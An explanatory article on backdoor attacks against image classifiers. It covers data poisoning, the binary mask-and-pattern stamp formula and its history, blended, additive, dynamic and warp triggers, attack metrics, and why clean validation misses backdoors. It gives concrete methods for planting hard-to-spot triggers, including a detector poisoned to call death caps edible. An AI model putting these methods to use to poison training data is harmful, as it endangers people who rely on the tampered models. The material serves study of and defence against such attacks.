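# Trojan Triggers as Masked Pixel Patterns in Poisoned Training Data for Convolutional Networks

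## Image classifiers, poisoned data and backdoors

A Trojan trigger is a pattern that makes a tampered image classifier return a label chosen by an attacker. On images without the pattern, the classifier behaves as its owner expects. In an example that later writers have reused, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a network that classifies street signs correctly but labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticky note on it. Researchers use the terms "backdoor" and "Trojan" interchangeably for this hidden behaviour.

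Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the classifier's training images. This works because of how computers represent images and how training uses them.

### Images and convolutional networks

A digital colour image is a three-dimensional array of numbers, indexed by height, width and colour channel. Each entry is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (full strength). Much of the research on backdoors uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Its images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each one takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the binary files store each labelled image as one byte for the label, followed by 1,024 red values, 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. An attacker can therefore turn the bottom-right pixel white by writing 255 in three places, and change the label by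 overwriting one byte.

A classifier turns this array into a list of probabilities, one per class, and answers with the class that has the highest. In a neural network the calculation runs through layers. Each layer takes the numbers a from the layer before it, forms weighted sums, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights w and the biases b.

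Each weighted sum in a convolutional layer covers only a small window of the previous layer, and every window uses the same set of weights, called a filter. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights and one bias. Sliding it over a CIFAR-10 image, with a border of zeros so that the window fits at the edges, produces a 32 × 32 grid of responses, which are high wherever the window matches the filter's pattern. A layer without these restrictions would need about 3.1 million weights to produce the same 1,024 outputs.

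Real layers have many filters, and each one produces its own grid. Pooling layers then shrink the grids, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so the exact position of a feature matters less. The network ends with one or more dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last one produces one score per class.

### Training on poisoned data

Training needs a set of N labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label, and a loss function L that measures how badly the network's output fits the label. The usual loss for classification is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

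θ* = arg min (1/N) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Finding the true minimum of the loss is generally intractable, so the software takes many small steps, each adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of images.

In data poisoning, an adversary controls part of the training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss on a poisoned set as the sum over the benign examples plus the sum over the poisoned ones. Whoever trains the network minimises this total with the usual loss function, which treats the attacker's examples like any others. If training can make both sums small at once, the network learns the ordinary classes from the benign examples and the attacker's rule from the poisoned ones.

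Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terms from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two in a small experiment. They first gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits, which lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy from 90.1% to 83.0%. Then they started again from the clean data, put a 3 × 3 white square in the corner of the same number of images, and labelled all of those images "0". Accuracy was still 89.8%, but the model classified 98.8% of other digits as "0" when they carried the square.

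Logistic regression is not a convolutional network. It has no hidden layers at all, so whatever makes backdoors possible, it isn't depth.

### What counts as a backdoor

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, define a backdoored model in two cases. Let f be a clean model, let T be the function that puts the trigger into an image, and let t be the target label, the class the attacker wants. A model g is a backdoored version of f if

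g(x) = f(x) when x does not carry the trigger, and

g(x) = t when x does.

T can be any function that takes an image and returns an image. Li and colleagues give as examples a yellow pad in the scene, a coloured logo, and a photo filter applied to the whole image. The most common choice is a stamp, which overwrites a fixed set of pixels with fixed values.

The definition is an ideal. Two networks from separate training runs rarely agree on every image, so in practice the first line means "about as accurate as f" and the second means "nearly always t". The definition is also narrower than the one Gu and colleagues started from, which let the wrong answer depend on the image and included attacks that aim for any wrong answer. Li and colleagues themselves describe a "partial backdoor", which responds to the trigger only on images from one class.

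The second line covers every image that carries the trigger, including a photograph that contains the pattern by accident. TrojAI's *Introduction*, the opening page of the documentation for a toolkit that builds Trojaned models for research, therefore lists rarity as a requirement, because a trigger that appeared in normal use or in test data would activate the backdoor and make users suspicious.

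### Measuring an attack

Since real attacks only approximate the definition, researchers measure each of its lines separately. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label, counting only images whose true class y is something else:

clean accuracy = P[g(x) = y]

attack success rate = P[g(T(x)) = t, given y ≠ t]

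Guo and colleagues exclude the target class in this way, as does *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, gives the formula without this restriction. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images belong to any given target class, so under the unrestricted formula a clean model that ignores the trigger would score about 9 or 10% by classifying those images correctly.

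Even with the restriction, a network without a backdoor can have an attack success rate above zero. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, then tested it on images containing the trigger, one class at a time. It classified 0.1% of the trucks as deer but 6.1% of the dogs as cats, because it confuses dogs with cats even without the trigger. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore indicate a weak backdoor for trucks classified as deer, but no backdoor for dogs classified as cats.

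The size of the attack needs a measure too, and here there are two in use. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the whole training set. The class poisoning rate is their share of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, so an attacker who alters 300 images of one class has poisoned

300 / 5,000 = 6% of the class, but 300 / 50,000 = 0.6% of the set.

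A poisoning rate can be given as a percentage of one class or of the whole training set. If only one class is poisoned and there are ten equal classes, the first figure is ten times the second. With a thousand equal classes, 6% of one class would be 0.006% of the set. Percentages from different papers are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same base.

If the attacker takes the 300 images from other classes and gives them the target label, the target class grows to 5,300 images and the class poisoning rate is 5.7%.

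### Two kinds of attacker

How much of this an attacker can arrange depends on their access. Guo and colleagues distinguish full control from partial control.

An attacker with full control trains the model and hands it over. Gu and colleagues considered this case because many users rent computing power or outsource training. In their setup, the user specifies the architecture and supplies the training data, and the trainer returns the weights. The trainer can add images, change labels, adjust the learning rate or set the weights by hand, but can't add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user would notice the changed architecture. The detector therefore has to fit inside the network the user asked for. Gu and colleagues mostly put it there by poisoning the training data, even though their attacker could have done much more.

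An attacker with partial control doesn't run the training and can only add or alter training images, for instance by leaving them on the internet for a data collector to pick up. Sometimes the attacker also controls the labels. This attacker is weaker than one who runs the training, and easier to catch, because the trainer can inspect the training set and spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit". This is why researchers study clean-label attacks, in which every altered image keeps a label that looks correct.

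In the reverse case, an attacker changes only labels and leaves every image intact. Dey and Islam tested one such attack, FLIP, which selects the labels to change by imitating the training of a conventionally backdoored model. They changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. Adding a faint wave pattern to test images from the source class then caused 99.7% of them to be classified as the target class, even though the pattern appeared in no training image. With a nine-pixel patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded on only 32.4%, whereas the original FLIP paper reported 99.9%. Label-only attacks can therefore work, but the evidence for small patches is mixed.

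### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a test image with a modification, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model misclassify it. The error can look the same as one caused by a backdoor trigger, such as labeling a stop sign "speed limit", but nobody has tampered with the model. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker searches for a change that fools the existing network, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the change first and then arranges for the network to respond to it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in their taxonomy that require control of both the training data and the test data.

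An attacker who poisons the training data can choose almost any pattern as the trigger, but an adversarial change has to be found by search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas the backdoors they construct require a secret key. A pattern stamped onto an image is harder to keep secret than such a key, because anyone who sees one stamped image can copy it.

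Gu and colleagues expected that a fix for adversarial examples would not also fix backdoors. A classifier is meant to recognise some property of an image and treat images with that property differently, and a backdoor is another case of this.

Researchers have found single patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, that cause unpoisoned models to misclassify many different images. A pattern that fools a model on most images is therefore not, on its own, proof of tampering.

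### Why clean validation images do not reveal a backdoor

The standard check on a new model is its accuracy on validation images, which are labelled images held back from training. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user accepts the model if this accuracy reaches a set threshold. The check fails to detect the backdoor because, by the two-case definition, g gives the same answers as f on images without the trigger and so has the same accuracy. If k out of V validation images carry the trigger, the backdoor can shift the measured accuracy by at most k/V. One such image among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would shift it by at most 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary variation between training runs can be much larger. When Dey and Islam repeated one of their poisoned training runs with three random seeds, clean accuracy varied by ±0.35 percentage points.

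A backdoor can slightly lower a model's accuracy on clean data. The label-only attack lowered the accuracy of Dey and Islam's network by about three points, and the largest drop in Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor runs was 3.3 points. To notice such a drop, the user needs to know what a clean model would have scored, and someone who outsourced the training or collected poisoned data has no clean model. In other runs, accuracy did not drop. One of Khan and Abusaqer's backdoored models, a random forest, classified one more of the 2,000 clean test digits correctly than its clean counterpart did, but it misclassified every stamped digit.

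Holding out part of a poisoned dataset for validation can make things worse. Some of the held-out images will carry both the trigger and the attacker's false label, so the backdoored model's answer on them will count as correct.

Measuring the attack success rate would expose the backdoor immediately, but a tester would have to apply T to the test images. For a stamp, T consists of the pixels to overwrite and their new values, which the attacker has kept secret.

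## The stamp: a binary mask and a pixel pattern

The usual notation for a stamp puts the attacker's choice of pixels into one array, the mask m, and their new values into another, the pattern p, and combines both with the image x:

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask has a 1 at every pixel that the trigger replaces and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern holds pixel values and has the same shape as the image. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two arrays, not matrix multiplication. In "1 − m", the 1 stands for an array of ones, so 1 − m is the mask with its zeros and ones swapped.

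Where m is 0, the formula gives 1 × x + 0 × p, the original pixel. Where m is 1, it gives 0 × x + 1 × p, the pattern's pixel.

### A worked example

This example uses a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, a mask over the bottom-right 2 × 2 block, and a pattern that alternates white (255) and black (0) in that block. A dot marks a pattern value that could be anything.

```
x (image)            m (mask)     p (pattern)          T(x) (stamped image)

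 10   20   30   40   0  0  0  0     .    .    .    .    10   20   30   40
 50   60   70   80   0  0  0  0     .    .    .    .    50   60   70   80
 90  100  110  120   0  0  1  1     .    .  255    0    90  100  255    0
130  140  150  160   0  0  1  1     .    .    0  255   130  140    0  255
```

The bottom-right pixel becomes (1 − 1) × 160 + 1 × 255 = 255. The top-left pixel stays at 10 because the mask multiplies the pattern's value there by 0.

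There are two common ways to measure how big this trigger is. The mask size is the number of ones in m, here 4. The Euclidean size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between T(x) and x. The four pixels change by +145, −120, −150 and +95, so it is

√(145² + 120² + 150² + 95²) = √66,950 ≈ 259

The mask size belongs to the stamp, but the 259 belongs to the stamp and this particular image together.

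### What follows from the formula

Stamping an image twice gives the same result as stamping it once. Putting T(x) back into the formula gives

T(T(x)) = (1 − m) ⊙ [(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p] + m ⊙ p

For a mask of zeros and ones, (1 − m) ⊙ (1 − m) is 1 − m and (1 − m) ⊙ m is 0 everywhere, so the right-hand side simplifies to (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, which is T(x). This depends on the mask being binary. With a mask value of 0.5, one application would keep half of the original pixel value and a second would leave a quarter.

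An image carries the stamp exactly when stamping it changes nothing, so that T(x) = x. An attacker has to choose m and p so that ordinary images don't already carry the stamp. In experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put bright pixels in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner is always dark in the clean images. A black stamp in the same place would have been useless, because every clean image would already have carried it.

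Every number in T(x) is copied from x or p, so if both arrays stay between 0 and 255, the stamped image does too and needs no rounding or clipping. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used the same formula for adversarial patches, which are visible adversarial examples confined to a small area. Some of its experiments let the pattern's values go outside the range of real pixels, so an ordinary image file could not store the result.

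The stamp destroys whatever was underneath it. In the example, even someone who knows both m and p can't recover the values 110, 120, 150 and 160. About 4.3 billion (256⁴) grey images match x outside those four pixels, and T turns all of them into the same stamped image. An attacker who wants the picture to look otherwise normal therefore has a reason to stamp a part that doesn't matter much. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues put their white test squares in the bottom right corner to avoid covering faces or traffic signs.

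Twelve of the sixteen pattern values in the example have no effect. Only the product m ⊙ p matters, so many different arrays p describe the same stamp, and comparing two patterns without their masks makes little sense. When Wang and colleagues compare a trigger recovered from a network with the one the attacker used, they show the mask multiplied by the pattern.

For the same reason, if p is a full-sized array, moving a stamp requires moving the pattern along with the mask. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) write in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker can paste the patch at different locations by varying m. In the example, however, shifting only the mask one column to the left would uncover two pattern values that nobody chose and cut off the right half of the checkerboard. Karmon and colleagues adjust both the mask and the pattern whenever they try a new location.

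Finally, subtracting x from both sides of the formula gives the change that the stamp makes:

T(x) − x = m ⊙ (p − x)

The change depends on the image x, although the mask m and pattern p do not. On an all-black image, the example's stamp changes two pixels by 255 and leaves the other two alone, a Euclidean change of about 361. If the corner already holds the opposite checkerboard, all four pixels flip and the change is 510. If it already holds the same checkerboard as the stamp, the change is 0. So, unlike an additive trigger, the stamp can't be reproduced by adding a single array to every image. A pixel under the mask doesn't change if it already has the pattern's value, which explains why *UMD* (2023), a paper on backdoor detection, uses an "approximately equal" sign between the number of changed pixels and the mask size.

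The ones in the mask need not form a single block. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeat a 3 × 3 pattern in all four corners, flipping each copy to suit its corner. Training software often mirrors and crops images at random, which can move a one-corner stamp to the wrong side or cut it off. Mirroring leaves the four-corner trigger unchanged, and cropping still leaves part of it visible. The four-corner mask covers 36 pixels, compared with 9 for a single corner.

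### How much of the image a stamp covers

Image sizes differ so much across datasets that a stamp's pixel count is hard to compare without converting it to a share of the image, which is the mask size divided by the number of pixels in the image. A 3 × 3 stamp on a CIFAR-10 image, such as the checkerboard that *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) places in the bottom right corner, covers 9 / 1,024 = 0.88%. A 24 × 24 stamp on a 224 × 224 photograph covers 576 / 50,176 = 1.15%. The second stamp has 64 times as many pixels but covers only about 1.3 times as large a share of its image.

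| Work | Stamp | Image | Pixels replaced | Share of image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues, digits | 1 × 1 | 28 × 28 | 1 | 0.13% |
| *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* | 3 × 3 | 32 × 32 | 9 | 0.88% |
| Wang and colleagues, video faces | 5 × 5 | 55 × 47 | 25 | 0.97% |
| Wang and colleagues, photographs of faces | 24 × 24 | 224 × 224 | 576 | 1.15% |
| Wang and colleagues, traffic signs | 4 × 4 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 1.56% |
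| Saha and colleagues | 30 × 30 | 224 × 224 | 900 | 1.79% |
| Wang and colleagues, digits | 4 × 4 | 28 × 28 | 16 | 2.04% |

Wang and colleagues describe all four of their stamps as roughly 1% of the image, though the one on digits covers more than that. A 3 × 3 stamp would cover only 0.018% of a 224 × 224 photograph, so describing a trigger as 3 × 3 means little without the image size.

### From words to a formula

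Gu and colleagues are usually cited for this kind of trigger, but they described their triggers in words and never wrote the formula. For digits, they used a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner. For street signs, they superimposed a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on each sign, using the box the dataset provided around the sign to place and scale the picture. The street-sign triggers therefore have no fixed mask, since each photograph needs its own m and a resized p. The paper's formal definition is a function that detects the trigger, returning 1 if an image has it and 0 if it doesn't, whereas T inserts the trigger.

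An actual rule for inserting one came the same year. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face recognition, with a pair of glasses as the trigger. They took pictures of glasses from the internet, in which some regions are transparent. Writing k for the picture and R(k) for its set of transparent pixels, they defined the result at row i and column j by cases:

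kᵢⱼ if (i, j) is not in R(k)

xᵢⱼ if (i, j) is in R(k)

This is already the stamp, with k as the pattern and R(k) as the set of pixels where the mask would be 0. Chen and colleagues also defined versions that blend the glasses with the face at a chosen ratio.

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues introduced the mask as an array, which they used to restrict a search for pixel values. Their attacker starts with an existing network and a shape, such as the Apple logo, and searches for pixel values inside the shape that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The mask M is a matrix of Boolean (true or false) values with the same dimensions as the network's input, and it has a 1 wherever the search may change the input. At each step, the algorithm computes how every input value should change, then multiplies that array by M, which cancels all changes outside the shape.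 In an illustration from the paper, colouring in the logo this way raises the neuron's value from 0.1 to 10. The account of the search contains no formula for stamping an image.

The full expression with ⊙ also dates from 2018, in the adversarial patches of Karmon and colleagues. Earlier work had mostly added faint noise to the whole image. They wanted visible noise that replaced a small area, and the mask was how they got it. (One line of their text has a minus sign where the plus should be. The equations for the search have it right.)

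It was defenders who needed the most general version. An attacker knows the trigger and can describe it in words, but Wang and colleagues wanted to search for an unknown one, so they needed a formula that covered every candidate:

x′ᵢⱼ꜀ = (1 − mᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ꜀ + mᵢⱼ · Δᵢⱼ꜀

Here Δ is the pattern, x′ is the stamped image, and c is the colour channel. Their mask may take any value from 0 to 1, so the search can adjust it in small steps. They note that earlier attacks used only 0 and 1, which makes them special cases of the formula.

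Later in 2019, Saha and colleagues returned to the binary mask to restate the original attack of Gu and colleagues. Li and colleagues gave the same binary formula in 2020, treating the trigger as a pair, a mask and a pattern. Guo and colleagues then rewrote the 2017 attack by cases. The formula is still in use. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the definition of the BadNets attack, although it does not appear in the BadNets paper.

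### Masks that differ between papers

The notation developed piecemeal, so the same letters mean different things in different papers. The table compares six papers. "Each pixel" means the mask has one entry per pixel, shared by all three colour channels, and "each number" means it has separate entries for red, green and blue.

| Work | Pattern | One mask entry for | Mask values | Meaning of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
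| Karmon and colleagues | δ | each number | 0 or 1 | replace |
| Wang and colleagues | Δ | each pixel | 0 to 1 | replace |
| Truong and colleagues | 𝒯(x) | each number | 0 or 1 | keep |
| Guo and colleagues | v | each pixel | 0 or 1 | replace |
| *Backdoor Vectors* | δ | each pixel | 0 or 1 | replace |
| Yu and colleagues | p | each number | 0 to 1 | replace |

The mask size of a stamp depends on whether the colour channels share mask entries. A 3 × 3 stamp on a colour image has mask size 9 if they do, as in *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), and 27 if each channel has its own entries. For the 24 × 24 stamp, the sizes are 576 and 1,728. A threshold on mask size that works under one convention is therefore off by a factor of three under the other.

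Separate entries for each channel are also slightly more expressive, because they let an attacker overwrite a pixel's red value without changing its green and blue values. A shared binary mask replaces all three values or none. Copying a shared mask three times gives a per-channel mask for the same stamp.

The entry most likely to cause a mistake is "keep". Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, put the ones in their mask at the positions the trigger will not alter. With a fully opaque trigger, their formula becomes

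𝒯(x) ⊙ (1 − m) + x ⊙ m

which is the usual stamp with m and 1 − m exchanged. One of their triggers is a black square, 22 pixels wide, on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. At each colour channel, the usual mask for it has 484 ones, and theirs has 49,692. Put a mask of their kind into the usual formula and it does the reverse of what they intended. In the 4 × 4 example, the corner would survive and the pattern would wipe out the other twelve pixels.

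Their notation is also easy to misread. They write p for the finished poisoned image and 𝒯 for the function that produces the pattern, whereas Li and colleagues write p for the pattern and T for the function that produces the finished image. Chen and colleagues' transparent set also marks the pixels to keep, but it is less confusing because nobody would mistake it for a mask.

### What the formula leaves out

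A backdoor attack needs several decisions that do not appear in the formula.

The stamp does not determine the image's label. Li and colleagues describe mislabelling the stamped images as a separate action by the attacker. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, each poisoned image may keep its original label or carry the attacker's target label. The same T can therefore be used in a relabelled attack or a clean-label attack.

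Another choice is how many images to stamp and what to do with the stamped copies. Gu and colleagues added them to the digit training set and kept the originals, so the set grew. Truong and colleagues also kept the originals, but replaced a clean image from the target class with each stamped copy. This kept every class the same size, so counting the images per class would not have revealed the attack.

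The formula also does not specify whether the stamp appears in the training images. In Saha and colleagues' attack, the poisoned training images contain no visible patch, and the attacker uses T on the victim's inputs only at test time.

Once p is fixed, T also does not depend on the network, although an attacker may choose p with a particular network in mind, as Liu and colleagues do. How a network classifies the stamped image depends on its training. When Gu and colleagues tested street signs bearing the yellow square, a network trained on clean data classified 82.0% of them correctly, while one they had trained to mislabel such signs at random classified 1.3% correctly.

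## Triggers that blend, add or move pixels

A stamp overwrites some pixels and leaves the others alone. Attackers have also tinted whole images, brightened scattered pixels by a few levels, bent the picture slightly and put real objects in front of a camera. Some of these triggers are stamps with different settings, and others don't fit the stamp formula at all. The boundary is easier to find with a slightly larger family of triggers:

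x′ = a ⊙ x + b

The arrays a and b have the same shape as the image, and the attacker fixes them before seeing any image. The array a sets how much of each original value remains, and b is what the attacker adds. Each number in x′ depends only on the number in the same place in x, so this family of triggers is pixelwise.

| Trigger | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary stamp | 0 or 1 | 0 wherever a is 1, the pattern's value wherever a is 0 |
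| Blend over the whole image | 1 − α | αp |
| Blend inside a mask | 1 − αm | αm ⊙ p |
| Additive trigger | 1 | δ |

### Blends

Chen and colleagues defined three functions for putting a pattern k into an image, including the one for opaque glasses. R(k) is again the set of transparent pixels, and the blend ratio α is the weight of the pattern in the mixture.

- Blended: αkᵢⱼ + (1 − α)xᵢⱼ at every pixel
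- Accessory: kᵢⱼ outside R(k), xᵢⱼ inside it
- Blended accessory: αkᵢⱼ + (1 − α)xᵢⱼ outside R(k), xᵢⱼ inside it

The blended and accessory functions are special cases of the blended-accessory function. If the pattern has no transparent pixels, R(k) is empty and the mixing formula applies to every pixel, which gives the blended function. If α is 1, the mixing formula reduces to kᵢⱼ, which gives the accessory function.

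A mask can express a blend if its values can be fractions, not just 0 or 1. The blended-accessory function is the formula of Wang and colleagues with a mask that equals α on the glasses and 0 elsewhere. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) allows a separate α for every number in the image.

In the earlier 4 × 4 example, the stamp wrote 255, 0, 0 and 255 into the bottom-right corner. A blend with α = 0.2 gives

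0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 255 = 139

0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 0 = 96

0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 0 = 120

0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 255 = 179

The four pixels change by +29, −24, −30 and +19, exactly a fifth of the changes the stamp made, and the Euclidean size of the change drops from 259 to 52. Someone who knows α and p can also recover the original values, which the stamp erased. For example, (139 − 0.2 × 255) / 0.8 = 110. If the blended values had to be rounded to whole numbers, the recovered ones can be off by one level.

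Both the pattern and α affect how visible a blend is. Chen and colleagues blended faces with a Hello Kitty cartoon and with random noise, both at α = 0.2. The cartoon showed up like a watermark, while the noise was hard to notice.

### Faint in training, strong in use

The attacker can use different values of α in training and at test time. In their blended-accessory attack, Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the training images at α = 0.2 and attacked the trained network at α = 1. The pattern should be faint in the training set because somebody may inspect the images. At test time the attacker mainly needs the trigger to work, and real glasses always appear at α = 1.

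On the pattern's pixels, a blend changes the image by α(p − x). Raising α from 0.2 to 1 multiplies this change by five and keeps its direction, so the weighted sums in the network's first layer shift five times as far as they did in training. This does not guarantee a higher score for the target label, because the later layers are non-linear. In the experiments, though, a stronger blend made the trigger work more often. A network trained on 115 images with the noise at 0.2 gave the target label to 54% of test images with the noise at 0.2, 97% at 0.5 and only 2% at 0.1.

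A faint pattern is harder to learn. Black-framed glasses needed about ten times as many poisoned images as purple sunglasses to reach the same success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the sunglasses cover more of the face.

### Additive triggers

An additive trigger adds the same array δ to every image. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) builds one by dividing the image into small square cells and brightening the same pixel in each cell by a constant. With 2 × 2 cells and a constant of 10, this changes 256 pixels of a 32 × 32 traffic-sign image. Within one colour channel, the Euclidean size of the change is √256 × 10 = 160. This is smaller than the four-pixel stamp's 259, although the trigger changes 64 times as many pixels.

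Liao and colleagues call δ a "perturbation mask", but it holds the amounts to add to pixels, unlike the stamp's mask, which marks which pixels are chosen.

No mask can express an additive trigger, even with fractional values. The mask formula multiplies the image by a = 1 − m and adds b = m ⊙ p. An additive trigger requires a = 1 everywhere, so m must be 0, which makes b 0 too. A mask can approximate an additive trigger only on some images. For example, a white pattern with a mask value of 10/255 can stand in for a trigger that adds 10 levels to every pixel, but only black pixels gain the full 10. Mid-grey pixels gain 5 and white pixels gain nothing.

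The additive trigger also falls slightly outside the pixelwise family because of clipping. Adding 10 to a pixel value of 250 gives 260, which an image file can't store, so the software reduces it to 255.

In their other design, Liao and colleagues computed the array by searching for a single small δ that pushed images of one class towards the target class in a surrogate model, with a cap on how far any pixel could change. This trigger usually succeeded on more than 90% of test images, whereas the regular grid stayed below 90%. Clean-label attacks also commonly use additive triggers, such as faint sine waves.

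### A pattern designed to excite a neuron

None of these formulas restricts how the attacker chooses p. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square because it resembled a sticky note. Liu and colleagues calculated their pattern from the network they were attacking, with the search described earlier, which changes only the pixels inside a fixed mask. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a layer, usually one in the middle of the network, and find the neuron in it whose incoming weights have the largest total absolute value.
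2. Fill the masked area with random values and set the rest of the input to 0.
3. Run the search until the squared gap between the neuron's output and a high target is small, or the allowed number of steps runs out.
4. Retrain the layers after that neuron so that its activity leads to the target label.

The search need not reach its target. For the Apple logo the target was 100, and a value of 10 was enough.

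The choice of neuron matters because some neurons barely respond to anything inside the mask. In a face recognition network, the search raised the selected neuron's activation from 0 to 107 but did not change that of a randomly chosen neuron. After retraining, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of triggered faces from the original dataset with the selected neuron and on 47.4% with the random one. Clean accuracy was also higher with the selected neuron, at 71.7% against 57.3%.

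Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a finished network but not its original training data, and they retrained only part of the network. They report that an arbitrary logo hardly works as a trigger in this setting. It affects a great many neurons a little and none of them much, so the attacker would have to enlarge many weights, which would make the network worse at its normal task. Arbitrary patterns worked well for Gu and colleagues and for Chen and colleagues, who assumed different access. When the poisoned images are present while the whole network trains, its filters can adapt to the pattern, so the pattern doesn't have to suit the filters in advance.

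The shape and opacity of the mask affected the attack's success rate. A watermark spread across the whole image succeeded on 59.1% of triggered faces, compared with 95.5% for the compact logo. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to pooling, which drops many of the watermark's weak, scattered responses. Opacity had a larger effect. The success rate fell from 98.8% for an opaque trigger to 59.2% at α = 0.5 and 36.2% at α = 0.3.

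### Stamps that change from image to image

All the triggers so far use the same arrays for every image. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ordinary stamp but varies its arrays. For each image, the attacker draws the mask at random from a set of locations and fills the pattern with new random values. If the attack has several target labels, each label gets its own region of the image, so the trigger's location indicates which label the network should give.

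Each poisoned image still fits the stamp formula, but no single mask and pattern fit them all. A 3 × 3 stamp has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, and a mask covering all of them would replace the entire image. Averaging the 900 masks doesn't help either, because it gives a value of about 0.01 at most pixels. That would produce a faint change across the whole image, which appears in none of the poisoned images.

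Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, let only the trigger's position vary. They measure coordinates from the corner of the patch, so the pattern moves with its mask. Their patches of random colours, between 2 × 2 and 8 × 8 pixels, worked anywhere in the image, with an average attack success rate of 99.8% across 50 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Fixing the position is therefore convenient for the attacker but not necessary.

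The mask and pattern can also depend on the image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) defines the trigger as a function g that takes an image and returns a mask m and a pattern p. A second network computes g and is trained together with the classifier. A trigger made for one image must have no effect on another, so some training images carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. On CIFAR-10, matching triggers succeeded 99.3% of the time, and the classifier correctly labeled 88.2% of images carrying a trigger made for another image.

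The formula restricts what counts as a trigger only if m and p stay the same for every image x. If they could depend on x, an attacker could set the mask to 1 everywhere and let p be the desired final image, so any change to any image would count as a "stamp".

*Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna, January 2026) describes an attack using mushroom photographs on YOLOv7, an object detector, which locates and names objects in a picture. A segmentation model called SAM outlines the mushroom in each photograph, and the attacker draws a circle of fixed size at the centre of the outlined area, in the mushroom's most common colour. The circle is the trigger, so the trigger's mask is different from SAM's mask, which marks the mushroom. The circle's position and colour depend on the photograph.

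The backdoored detector identified every marked death cap in the test as an edible species. Its precision on clean photographs of the two species also fell, by about 10 and 13 percentage points. The stamp formula changes the image by m ⊙ (p − x), so a plain circle matching the colour of a perfectly even-coloured mushroom would change nothing and could not act as a trigger. Dridi and colleagues suggest adding a cross-hatched texture, which would leave something to detect.

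### Warps

A warp moves the existing content of an image and adds none. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write it as

B(x) = W(x, M)

The warping field M specifies, for each pixel of the new image, where in the old image to take its value from. When that place falls between pixels, the software interpolates. To build M, Nguyen and Tran assign random shifts to a 4 × 4 grid of points, scale the shifts down, and interpolate smoothly to get a shift for every pixel. They use the same M for every image.

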